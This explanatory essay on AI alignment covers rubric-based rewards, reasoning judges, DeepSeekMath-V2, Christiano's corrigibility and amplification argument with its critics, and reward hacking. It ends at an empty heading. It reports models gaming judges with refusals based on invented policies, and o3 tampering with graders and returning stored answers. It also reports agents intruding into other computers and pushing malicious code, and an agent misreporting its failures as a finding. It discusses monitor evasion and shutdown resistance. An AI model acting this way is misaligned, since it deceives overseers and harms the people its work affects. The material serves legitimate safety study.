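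1. A strong model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items. It labels each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge model scores each answer against the rubric.
4. GRPO trains the model on these scores, as it did for R1.

In one version, the judge checks each item separately and the reward is

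r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer satisfies item j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the item's weight. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, pitfalls 0.9, important items 0.7 and optional items 0.3. A verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with one item.

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one item of each kind, so the weights add up to 2.9. An answer that satisfies every item except the essential advice to call an ambulance still scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. Gunjal and colleagues found such fixed weights brittle. They got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10.

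Researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. In one experiment, they trained the model in several ways on 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
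| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A doctor's rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Dividing the judgement into items helped a lot, and a model could write the items about as well as a doctor. But the best rubrics took their content from a reference answer, which does not exist for a question that nobody can answer yet. The main HealthBench tests also used the same judge that had supplied the rewards, GPT-4o-mini, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, which depends much less on a judge's biases, was up to 7% higher than with training on overall ratings.

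Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad steps in mathematical reasoning, which an answer check would miss. It also reports that training on a mixture of checkable problems and rubric-scored questions worked better than using either alone. DeepSeek-V4 similarly uses written criteria, and the model being trained judges its own answers against them.

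### Judges that reason first

A judge model may do better if it writes a chain of thought before giving its verdict. To teach it this by reinforcement learning, developers need to know which verdicts are right. In *J1* (2025), a model generates a high-quality and a low-quality response to the same request, and training rewards the judge for picking the better one. This makes the judge's verdicts checkable even when the request is open-ended. The resulting judges beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at comparing responses to such requests, though R1 was better at judging responses to problems with known answers. The method works only to the extent that developers can produce a response they know is worse.

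A model that does well on tests of judging can still work poorly as a judge for training other models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges by using them to train other models. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, score answers from 0 to 9 and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller Qwen models to predict those scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and were then improved through reinforcement learning.

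After this training, the two kinds of judge agreed with the standard almost equally well. But when models were trained with non-reasoning judges, the training reward kept rising while the standard's scores began to fall. With reasoning judges, the standard's scores rose to a very high level, and judges that reasoned for longer produced better-scoring models. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not close the gap.

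The high scores were misleading, however, because the trained models had learned to write refusals based on invented policies, and the standard also scored these highly. By writing such refusals, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

This result bears on Christiano's hope that a team of the smartest agents so far could oversee a slightly smarter one. The model in training was far smaller than gpt-oss-120b and still learned to deceive it. But Christiano wanted the overseer to see into the agent's reasoning, and these judges saw only the finished response.

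### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. Ten months after R1, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) described how DeepSeek had trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker. DeepSeek first trained a verifier to judge the proofs.

The training problems came from a collection of 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and then predict the score. For an expert score s and a predicted score s′, its reward was

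1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while citing problems that didn't exist. The mathematicians also scored some of the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems in an analysis are real and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before.

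Next, DeepSeek trained a generator to write a proof and then assess it. If the output has the right format, the generator's reward is

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the rated quality of its self-assessment. When m is 1, a correct proof that the generator rates as correct earns 1. A proof with small errors earns 0.62 if the generator rates it accurately and 0.50 if it rates it as correct. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if rated accurately and 0 if rated as correct. The generator therefore earns the most by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes.

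As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training examples. DeepSeek eventually produced these automatically:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, several meta-verifications vote on whether the problem is real.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score pass this vote, the proof gets that score.
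4. If no reported problem passes, the proof gets 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining unclear cases or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and in checks, its scores agreed well with those of experts.

Repeating the analysis makes the procedure much more sensitive. If the verifier detects a flaw in only 10% of its analyses, at least one of 64 independent analyses will detect it with probability 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%. But repetition doesn't help with the kinds of flaws the verifier never detects, and proofs with those flaws enter the next round's training data as correct.

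For the hardest problems, DeepSeek had the finished model write 64 proofs, analyse each 64 times and revise the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

### Where the resemblance to amplification ends

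DeepSeek's scoring procedure is an amplify-then-distill loop for the overseer. Many calls to the verifier and meta-verifier produce a more reliable score than one call, and the next verifier learns from those scores. The procedure also splits the checking into finding a flaw and confirming it. Rubrics similarly split a judgement into parts, and reasoning judges take more time to reach one. In each case, a model with more time or help produces the training signal for another model, as in Cotra's loop.

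But DeepSeek fixed the goal at the start, with written criteria and expert scores, instead of relying on a person who takes part in every round. Later rounds extended those judgements to harder proofs.

Proofs also suit this method unusually well, because they are either valid or not, and confirming an error that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. The same isn't true of many policy questions. If one copy of a model produces the objection that a new tax will reduce investment, that objection may be as hard for another copy to assess as the tax itself.

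None of these systems used amplified oversight alone to train a model past human judgement. DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest, because its final rounds of training needed no human scores and it beat the best human contestant on the Putnam. But experts could still judge its proofs, and DeepSeek relied on them to start the training, check the automatic scores and mark the final results.

A developer who built a system with better judgement than people would also have trouble showing that it was better. In mathematics, the developer could train a verifier on ordinary-language proofs, have it judge proofs that experts cannot settle, and later translate those proofs into Lean to see whether it was right. For economic policy, the only comparable test is to wait for the results.

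### Does practice on checkable problems carry over?

Developers could avoid the problem of judging open-ended work if training on mathematics and programming made models better at everything else. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model. Each training run used 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm, and only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward differed. The rewards came either from checking answers or from a reward model trained on human preferences.

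| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | Arena-Hard (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved open-ended conversation considerably, but much less than training on conversation did. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, still scored below the model trained on conversation, reaching only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Changing the reward while keeping the mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points, so the model needed both open-ended prompts and a reward for the quality of the whole answer.

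Training on conversation also improved performance in mathematics and programming, almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. The model trained with checked answers did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% on recent AIME exams against 11.7% for the model trained on conversation.

These models were small, and in the open-ended tests another language model chose between responses to ordinary requests. Such tests measure whether a model gives answers that readers are likely to prefer, which is quite different from planning a policy or judging research.

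### Freelance projects and office work

Tests of real work better show how far models have come. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

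The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, an Epoch researcher tried to automate their job, and the AI failed every task. In the autumn, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. They stressed that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of that work.

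The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. By contrast, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

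Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models and graded the work by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is a serious flaw in a model that is supposed to grade its own training.

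### Can agents do open-ended research?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised a test they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and additional computing for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

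The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the original researchers' but ruled them out using small or artificial datasets. In both cases, they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in almost all the same ways when run on one of the papers.

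The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results when they should have redesigned the experiments. A better judge would therefore not have been enough, at least without training that taught the agents to act on its criticism.

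The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues thought the papers were too weak for these biases to explain the result.

### A growing gap or a closing one?

Three members of that team, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), drew a broader conclusion in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that most evidence about AI automating AI research comes from tasks with easily checked results and may reveal little about the rest of the job.

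The opposing view is that general reinforcement learning is closing the gap, because rubrics and reward models extend it to open-ended work and some skills carry over from mathematics. The best evidence for rapid progress is the Remote Labor Index's rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. Epoch's top score also rose from 65% to 82% between its October and November reports. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick judged Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He added in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

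None of these results isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, since new models also differ in size, pretraining and the tools they can use. Part of the rise in the index may come from agents finishing more jobs. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues pointed out that 35.7% of the failures in 2025 were incomplete or malformed work.

The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because open-ended work can improve quickly while checkable work improves even faster. Nobody has a common scale for comparing a freelance video with a proof of a famous conjecture. The tests also cover different kinds of open-ended work. A freelance project comes with a client's brief, and a reviewer can compare the result with a professional's. In the shadow evaluations, much of the work was deciding what evidence would answer the question. Rubrics help most when someone already knows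 what a good answer contains, so they suit freelance projects better.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers and with newer models, including Claude Fable 5. If the original researchers start accepting the agents' papers, that will remove the most direct evidence for a growing chasm.

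## Why was alignment expected to survive repeated amplification?

Christiano thought that an AI roughly on its overseers' side would help them correct its remaining faults, so errors would shrink with each round instead of accumulating. He set out this view in an essay he warned was "rambling", *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017).

Three months earlier, Christiano's induction had required every agent in the chain to be benign, meaning that it acted on its users' preferences. This requirement was fragile because nobody can specify those preferences exactly, and a slightly distorted version might drift further with each copy. In June he wrote that he should have been arguing for corrigibility instead. Even without a complete account of what people value, an AI can know that they want the truth and want to be able to switch it off.

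His argument rests on four premises:

- The first agent is corrigible.
- A person working with many corrigible copies forms a system that is also corrigible.
- Distillation reproduces that system's behaviour without adding new aims.
- A corrigible agent wants its successor to be more corrigible, so small errors shrink.

Cotra's summary of the loop lists the second and third conditions among its requirements. It also requires that some people can solve arbitrarily hard problems by delegating to assistants. Cotra considered these conditions necessary but probably not sufficient.

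### An agent that wants correction

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, since it will achieve less of its current goal if it starts pursuing a different one. Christiano thought this did not apply to agents that act on their overseer's short-term preferences, which he called act-based. Those preferences include how the agent itself should behave, so such an agent turns off when someone presses the off button because the overseer prefers that. Its designers don't have to balance its incentives to get it to turn off.

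One such design is the approval-directed agent, which predicts how happy the overseer would be with an action before taking it. If the agent is considering an action because it would mislead the overseer, the agent should easily predict that the overseer would object. Christiano thought this prediction was much easier than devising the deception, and he expected agents to get better at predicting objections as they became smarter.

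Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, builds on an earlier distinction by Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the overseer's future rating can gain by manipulating the overseer, whereas one that judges its plans by what the overseer would think of them now gives a low score to any plan to brainwash the overseer. Byrnes compares the second agent to people who take pride in being honest. They would not trick someone they admire into thinking them honest, because they can already imagine that person disapproving of the trick.

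Byrnes rejects iterated amplification but wants to keep this idea, and names two problems with it. No real person could assess the billions of plans an AI considers, so the AI needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, and the stand-in's assessments may be wrong. The stand-in is also limited to the overseer's knowledge, so it cannot assess a plan that depends on physics nobody has worked out. Christiano's research offered answers to both problems, but Byrnes does not find them convincing.

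Christiano distinguished this kind of corrigibility from obedience as a means to an end. Suppose an AI cooperates with its overseer only because doing so serves the long-term values they share. If its version of those values differs slightly from the overseer's, the two become adversaries and the AI stops cooperating.

Yudkowsky also worried that a principle an AI learned while it was less capable than people might lead to extreme behaviour once a far more capable version reconsidered it. Christiano replied in a postscript that the AI would learn how to reason from "human supervision over reasoning steps", and that corrigibility would become part of how it reasoned rather than a principle for it to reconsider. He conceded that learned corrigibility cannot protect against failures of the learning process.

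### Corrigible parts and the whole system

Yudkowsky used a version of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room to challenge the inference that a system made of aligned parts is itself aligned. In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and the room as a whole carries on a conversation in Chinese. The person understands none of the conversation and, as Yudkowsky put it, has no way to express a taste in restaurant orders.

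In his critique, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky considered copies of an agent that each work for a day and pass messages to one another. He asked how copies that can learn algebra in a day could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus. He argued that an agent's alignment extends only to what it understands, so if the copies succeeded by blindly carrying out steps of a larger computation, their good intentions would have no effect on that computation.

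Christiano argued that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever earns the highest score. He therefore wanted to start with agents that contained no harmful search, and combine them in a way that added ability without adding such a search. He said he was not assuming that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned".

Yudkowsky then described how one could arise. With enough copies, the group might run something like an evolutionary algorithm that searches for outputs its members approve of. A process much smarter than the members would probably find ways to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this would put them "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can divide hard thinking into parts without such a search, and proposed testing this with experiments on simple tasks. The teams of AI agents tested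 in 2026 often behaved less safely than single agents, but those teams had no person combining the answers.

### Copying without new aims

Yudkowsky liked the idea of exactly copying a trustworthy person, but he thought it demanded too much ability. Beating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier than imitating his play so closely that a scholar can't tell the difference. A system that could copy people perfectly would need all their abilities in addition to its own. Developers would then already have a very powerful AI, and would need some other way to trust it before using it to make the copies.

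MIRI's published exchange also covers a possible way to get honest copies from untrusted systems. Developers train a million different predictors of human behaviour, compare their forecasts with what real people do, and discard the dishonest ones. Yudkowsky estimated how long this would take if a dishonest predictor diverted only one millionth of its probability to harmful messages. Each honest observation then lowers its odds by a factor of 0.999999, so after n observations the factor is

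0.999999ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 7 million observations. Each observation is one person thinking for a day, so that is about 19,000 years of human thought, and Yudkowsky thought the real number might be far higher. Christiano believed cleverer mathematics could reduce this to a few observations per bad predictor, but he had already become pessimistic about large collections of predictors for other reasons.

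Less exact copies are easier to make, but their safety depends on how they differ from the original. Yudkowsky would have trusted a copy of Christiano that was certain to differ only by being slightly less intelligent, but not one that merely passed as Christiano in conversation, because it might do any harm that people couldn't detect.

The X-and-only-X problem is that developers can test whether a program does X, but have no comparable test for whether the system that wrote it was aiming at X and nothing else. In Yudkowsky's example, a program that solves a Rubik's Cube also sends phone signals, yet it passes every test of whether it solves the cube. A careful team has to solve a new research problem that a careless team can skip by training only on the test. Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this kind could plausibly add two years to the development of a safe system.

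Christiano wrote that reinforcement learning on an objective X selects only for X but is liable to produce an agent that pursues some other aim Y. Since he did not rely on perfect imitation, he needed two other safeguards.

One safeguard was informed oversight. The overseer might use a second model, which shares the weaker agent's weights and generates explanations, to understand the agent's thinking. The overseer has to be smarter than the agent, so this safeguard depends on amplification having worked up to that point.

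Christiano also wanted to train against the worst case, since an agent that behaves well on average may still fail catastrophically on a rare input. He had three candidate methods: searching for inputs that make the agent misbehave, proving that no such input exists, and inspecting the agent's internal workings. He wanted to prevent only malign failures, in which an agent applies its intelligence to a harmful end. Training makes a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something on the training data, so he hoped that inspecting the network on that data could reveal a harmful part before it caused damage.

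Later experiments suggest that copying safe behaviour is not enough by itself to preserve alignment. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models to answer as they would if they had also seen extra text, such as harmless feedback. Each trained model then taught the next. The models at first handled every harmful request in the training set safely, but after repeated rounds some complied with most of the harmful requests in a separate test. The effect grew with model size, and it did not occur when the extra text told the model not to help.

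Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the feedback slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that each round makes the change larger. Their loop had no overseer, but the models' answers to the training requests also became less safe, so someone reading them could have stopped the process. The result is therefore evidence against relying on imitation alone, which Christiano did not do, and it did not test his two safeguards.

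### What a basin of attraction is

Christiano thought corrigibility had a broad basin of attraction, meaning that AIs starting anywhere in a wide region around it would move towards it. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer wanted that idea corrected, so it would help correct it and try to build even better successors. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than on a balance beam.

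Some made-up numbers show what this would mean over many rounds. Suppose each round of training adds one unit of error, and the agent and its overseers first remove half of the error left from the round before. The error after n + 1 rounds is then

eₙ₊₁ = ½eₙ + 1

If each round adds one unit of error and correction halves the error carried over from the previous round, the total goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and never reaches 2. Without correction, it goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and keeps growing. If an agent stops cooperating once its error exceeds 5, the uncorrected chain fails in the sixth round, while the corrected one fails only if a single round adds more than about 4 units. This is why Christiano thought he could treat failures as separate events to prevent, rather than worry about every slight imperfection. He called the argument a simplification and "not at all formal".

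An agent that only pretends to be corrigible while it waits for a chance to rebel might look as safe as a corrigible one. When a reader raised this, Christiano replied that such an agent is outside the basin of corrigibility. Training against the worst case was therefore needed to prevent such agents.

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai asks whether the argument also needs a second basin, one that leads people and AI together towards better values. A corrigible AI helps its overseers get what they want, but their own values may be distorted. One commenter replied that each new AI refers back to the living overseer rather than to its predecessor's idea of the overseer, which stops errors from building up from one AI to the next. This doesn't correct distortions in the overseer's own values, which were Dai's concern.

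Loops that retrain the judge do not automatically correct themselves either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers often retrain the reward model on the main model's latest answers, hoping to remove its blind spots. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show how this can have the opposite effect. The full incentive for an answer has two parts:

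effective reward = r + ⟨g, I⟩

r is the reward model's score for the answer, I is the change that training on the answer would make to the reward model, and g is the direction of change that would raise the main model's average score. Standard training uses only r, so the main model exploits the reward model's blind spots, and the feedback on those answers reinforces the errors. In small-scale tests, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Gauthier and colleagues prove their results under strong assumptions about the reward model, but the finding fits Christiano's view that the overseer must be more capable than the system it trains.

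### Is the basin a misleading picture?

Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that people will stop correcting faults before they have fixed the important ones. They can correct only faults they notice and understand, and Gillen expects them to run out of these quickly.

In Gillen's analogy, someone has to build a new kind of cargo ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. Lake tests soon reveal leaks and poor handling, but not the effects of storms, salt and age, which the builder has to predict from a theory of ships. For AI, the storm corresponds to the point when a system has helped to run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Gillen thinks researchers have no adequate theory of what happens then.

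The numbers above change a good deal if some errors stay hidden. Suppose every test misses the same quarter of each round's new error. Nobody removes that quarter, so the hidden error grows by 0.25 each round. The total error passes 5 in the fifteenth round, although the visible error never exceeds 1.5.

Gillen thinks machine learning makes this worse, because the easiest remedy for bad behaviour is to train against examples of it. The behaviour disappears, but developers can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test. Gillen also thinks a corrigible AI would help less than Christiano hoped, because it too would be guessing about how it will change. Gillen compares such an AI to a person whose good habits come from wanting to please their parents, and who drops some of those habits after examining them closely.

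One commenter questioned whether the change would be that abrupt, and asked why an AI could not notice a problem early and report it while it still wanted to. Gillen answered that such changes of mind usually happen quickly once someone pays attention to the question. The commenter pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, which Gillen accepted as a decent analogy. Another commenter expected a capable AI to take over more and more of the work of learning what people want, so that correction would not depend on what humans could spot.

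Gillen considers the step-by-step approach "near guaranteed to fail". Gillen reached this estimate by imagining many faults that would pass every available test, and acknowledges that looking for such faults could lead someone to overestimate the danger. The argument is strongest against relying on tests of behaviour and weaker against Christiano's full proposal, in which the overseer also inspects the agent's reasoning, though Gillen doubts that developers will be able to do this well enough.

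### Corrigibility as a training target

Some researchers think corrigibility won't appear by itself and want to train for it directly. Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, unlike Christiano, does not expect it to emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's local preferences, and proposes making it the AI's only goal. Such an AI would have no other goals to protect, so it would have no reason to resist becoming more corrigible.

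Harms has since accepted much of Gillen's criticism, including the point that a small change to a network may greatly change how corrigible it is. Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values, because developers might recover from a near miss.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes training methods based on the idea, including reinforcement learning with a mathematical measure of corrigibility, human feedback focused on deference, and written principles combined with deliberate attempts to provoke disobedience. Harms later discarded his own formula for such a measure after finding that an AI could maximise it by taking over and making the world as bad as possible. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in October 2025 that essentially nobody had yet tested the proposal in practice.

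*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a more precise result, a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts updates. In one example, an agent must cross a grid to reach a target. On the way it passes a square that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere blocks such requests. The agent goes out of its way to press the button if developers forbid it to refuse shutdown, and it tries to trigger the request if they reward it for shutting down.

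Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse updates at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort blocking them. It then gives the agent a new reward at the moment it chooses an action:

new reward = value of the action under the old goal if the agent refused updates + δ if it accepts them

The bonus δ can be tiny. With a bonus of 0.1 and invented values for the old goal, the choices look like this:

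| Action | Old goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if a request comes. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that does not place value on what goals the agent has, and that it does not reduce performance before an update request arrives. An extension makes the agent pass the property to any new agents it creates.

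This answers the old objection that a useful goal must give an agent a reason to resist correction. But the proof assumes the agent already has the transformed goal, and training may produce an agent with a different one. An agent with the transformed goal also accepts correction without looking for its own faults, so the transformation alone would not make errors shrink as Christiano expected.

### What outcome rewards remove

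Christiano's argument depends on how developers train the system, particularly on who supplies the feedback. Each premise requires something that training on outcome rewards alone does not provide.

| Premise | What it needs from training | Training on outcome rewards alone |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent is corrigible | An overseer who approves or disapproves of its actions | A check of the final answer |
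| The larger system stays corrigible | A person who directs the copies and adds no harmful search | A model that directs its own reasoning |
| Distillation adds no new aims | A smarter overseer with insight into the agent, and training against the worst case | Stronger weight on whatever passed the check |
| Successors become more corrigible | An agent and overseers who look for errors in its aims | Corrections only to errors that change the score |

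The difference lies in what the reward can take into account, not in the use of reinforcement learning. Christiano also preferred to distil by maximising the overseer's approval, which could depend on how an agent reached its answer. A program that compares R1's boxed number with a known solution cannot assess how R1 reached it. This leaves developers in the position Yudkowsky described, able to test for X but not for X alone, and without the smarter overseer Christiano was counting on to notice anything else.

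The basin argument also relied on a source of correction that outcome rewards don't provide. In the 2018 scheme, an agent that understood its overseer's wishes imperfectly would help the overseer improve the next version. Training with an outcome reward produces the next version by reinforcing the attempts that scored well, so it doesn't correct a change in the model's aims that leaves its answers the same. Developers also train models to be honest and obedient, so a reasoning model may still be corrigible, but that would be a result of this other training rather than of the process that improved its reasoning.

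## What did training on outcomes do to honesty and corrigibility?

Reasoning models sometimes cheat to get a better score, even when they can say that their users would object. During security tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, apparently to learn how they would be scored, and an Anthropic model created fake accounts to push malicious code into a real software project.

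Christiano and colleagues warned in 2018 that aggressively optimising a proxy could lead to pathological behaviour. In programming, people want a program that works, but the proxy is usually a set of tests. A model can pass the tests by writing a working program or by tampering with them, and it receives the same outcome reward either way.

Training can reinforce even rare cheating. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming problem whose tests contain a mistake, so that no honest program can pass. If all the attempts are honest, they all fail and the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. If one attempt alters the tests and passes, it gets an advantage of +3.87, and each honest attempt gets −0.26. Training on this problem can therefore only teach the model to alter the tests. Impossible problems also played a part in the two main incidents of 2026, although those happened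 during testing rather than training.

### Cheating on METR's tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noticed in 2025 that new models were getting impossibly high scores on some of its tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and METR would compare the program's output with a known correct answer. o3's program found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. On another task, o3 replaced the grader with one that passed everything, then submitted a trivial program.

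METR tested o3 on two sets of tasks in software development and AI research. o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on the larger set, HCAST. On the other set, RE-Bench, it cheated more than 43 times as often, or in about 30% of runs or more, and it cheated in every run of one task. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program, or because the tasks were harder.

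The true rates may be higher. METR compared two ways of finding cheating in runs by an older Anthropic model. Checking unusually high scores found three cases, and having another model read the transcripts found four. Both methods found two of the same cases, so of the five cases in total, the score check missed two and the transcript review missed one.

o3 could often tell that it was cheating. After it produced its plan for the graphics-chip task, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes. METR also added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research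 that had real consequences, though METR acknowledged that o3 might have recognised the story as contrived.

People who did the same tasks earned more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one case in which a person had cheated the way the models did. This comparison makes the models look somewhat worse than it should, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally caught them doing so.

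These tests did not reward o3 for its score, so METR took the cheating as evidence of a habit learned in training, where a higher score does bring a higher reward. On one set of programming problems, o3 often wrote code to read stored answers that did not exist, which fits this explanation. The explanation is still an inference, since METR did not observe o3's training.

The same explanation could account for why a model that cheats on programming tasks behaves well in conversation. METR thought its tasks were probably more like the environments where developers train models to get high scores than those where they train models to follow instructions. More training to follow instructions, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop the cheating. But METR expected similar behaviour wherever training rewards a score, including a judge's opinion. One example is the small model that learned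 to win high marks from a much larger judge by writing refusals based on invented policies.

### Why punishing cheats can backfire

METR warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat less visibly. It cited an OpenAI finding that training models not to exploit a task sometimes led to cleverer cheating that was harder to detect.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, while a cheat always passes the tests. Passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, but an attempt that the monitor catches earns −1. The monitor catches 90% of crude cheats and 10% of subtle ones.

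| Kind of attempt | Average reward without a monitor | Average reward with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Crude cheat | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Subtle cheat | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The monitor removes the incentive for crude cheating, but subtle cheating still earns far more reward than honest work. METR preferred to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then repair them. After a repair, neither crude nor subtle cheating that relied on the flaw would earn any reward. Repairs take more effort, and they work only for cheats that someone recognises.

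METR called the cheating itself "relatively benign (if annoying)" and worried more that training on flawed tasks might favour less corrigible models. A corrigible model is unlikely to cheat, so it scores worse on these tasks than a model that does. The favoured models would include any that cheat to stop training from removing their other aims.

### The attack on Hugging Face

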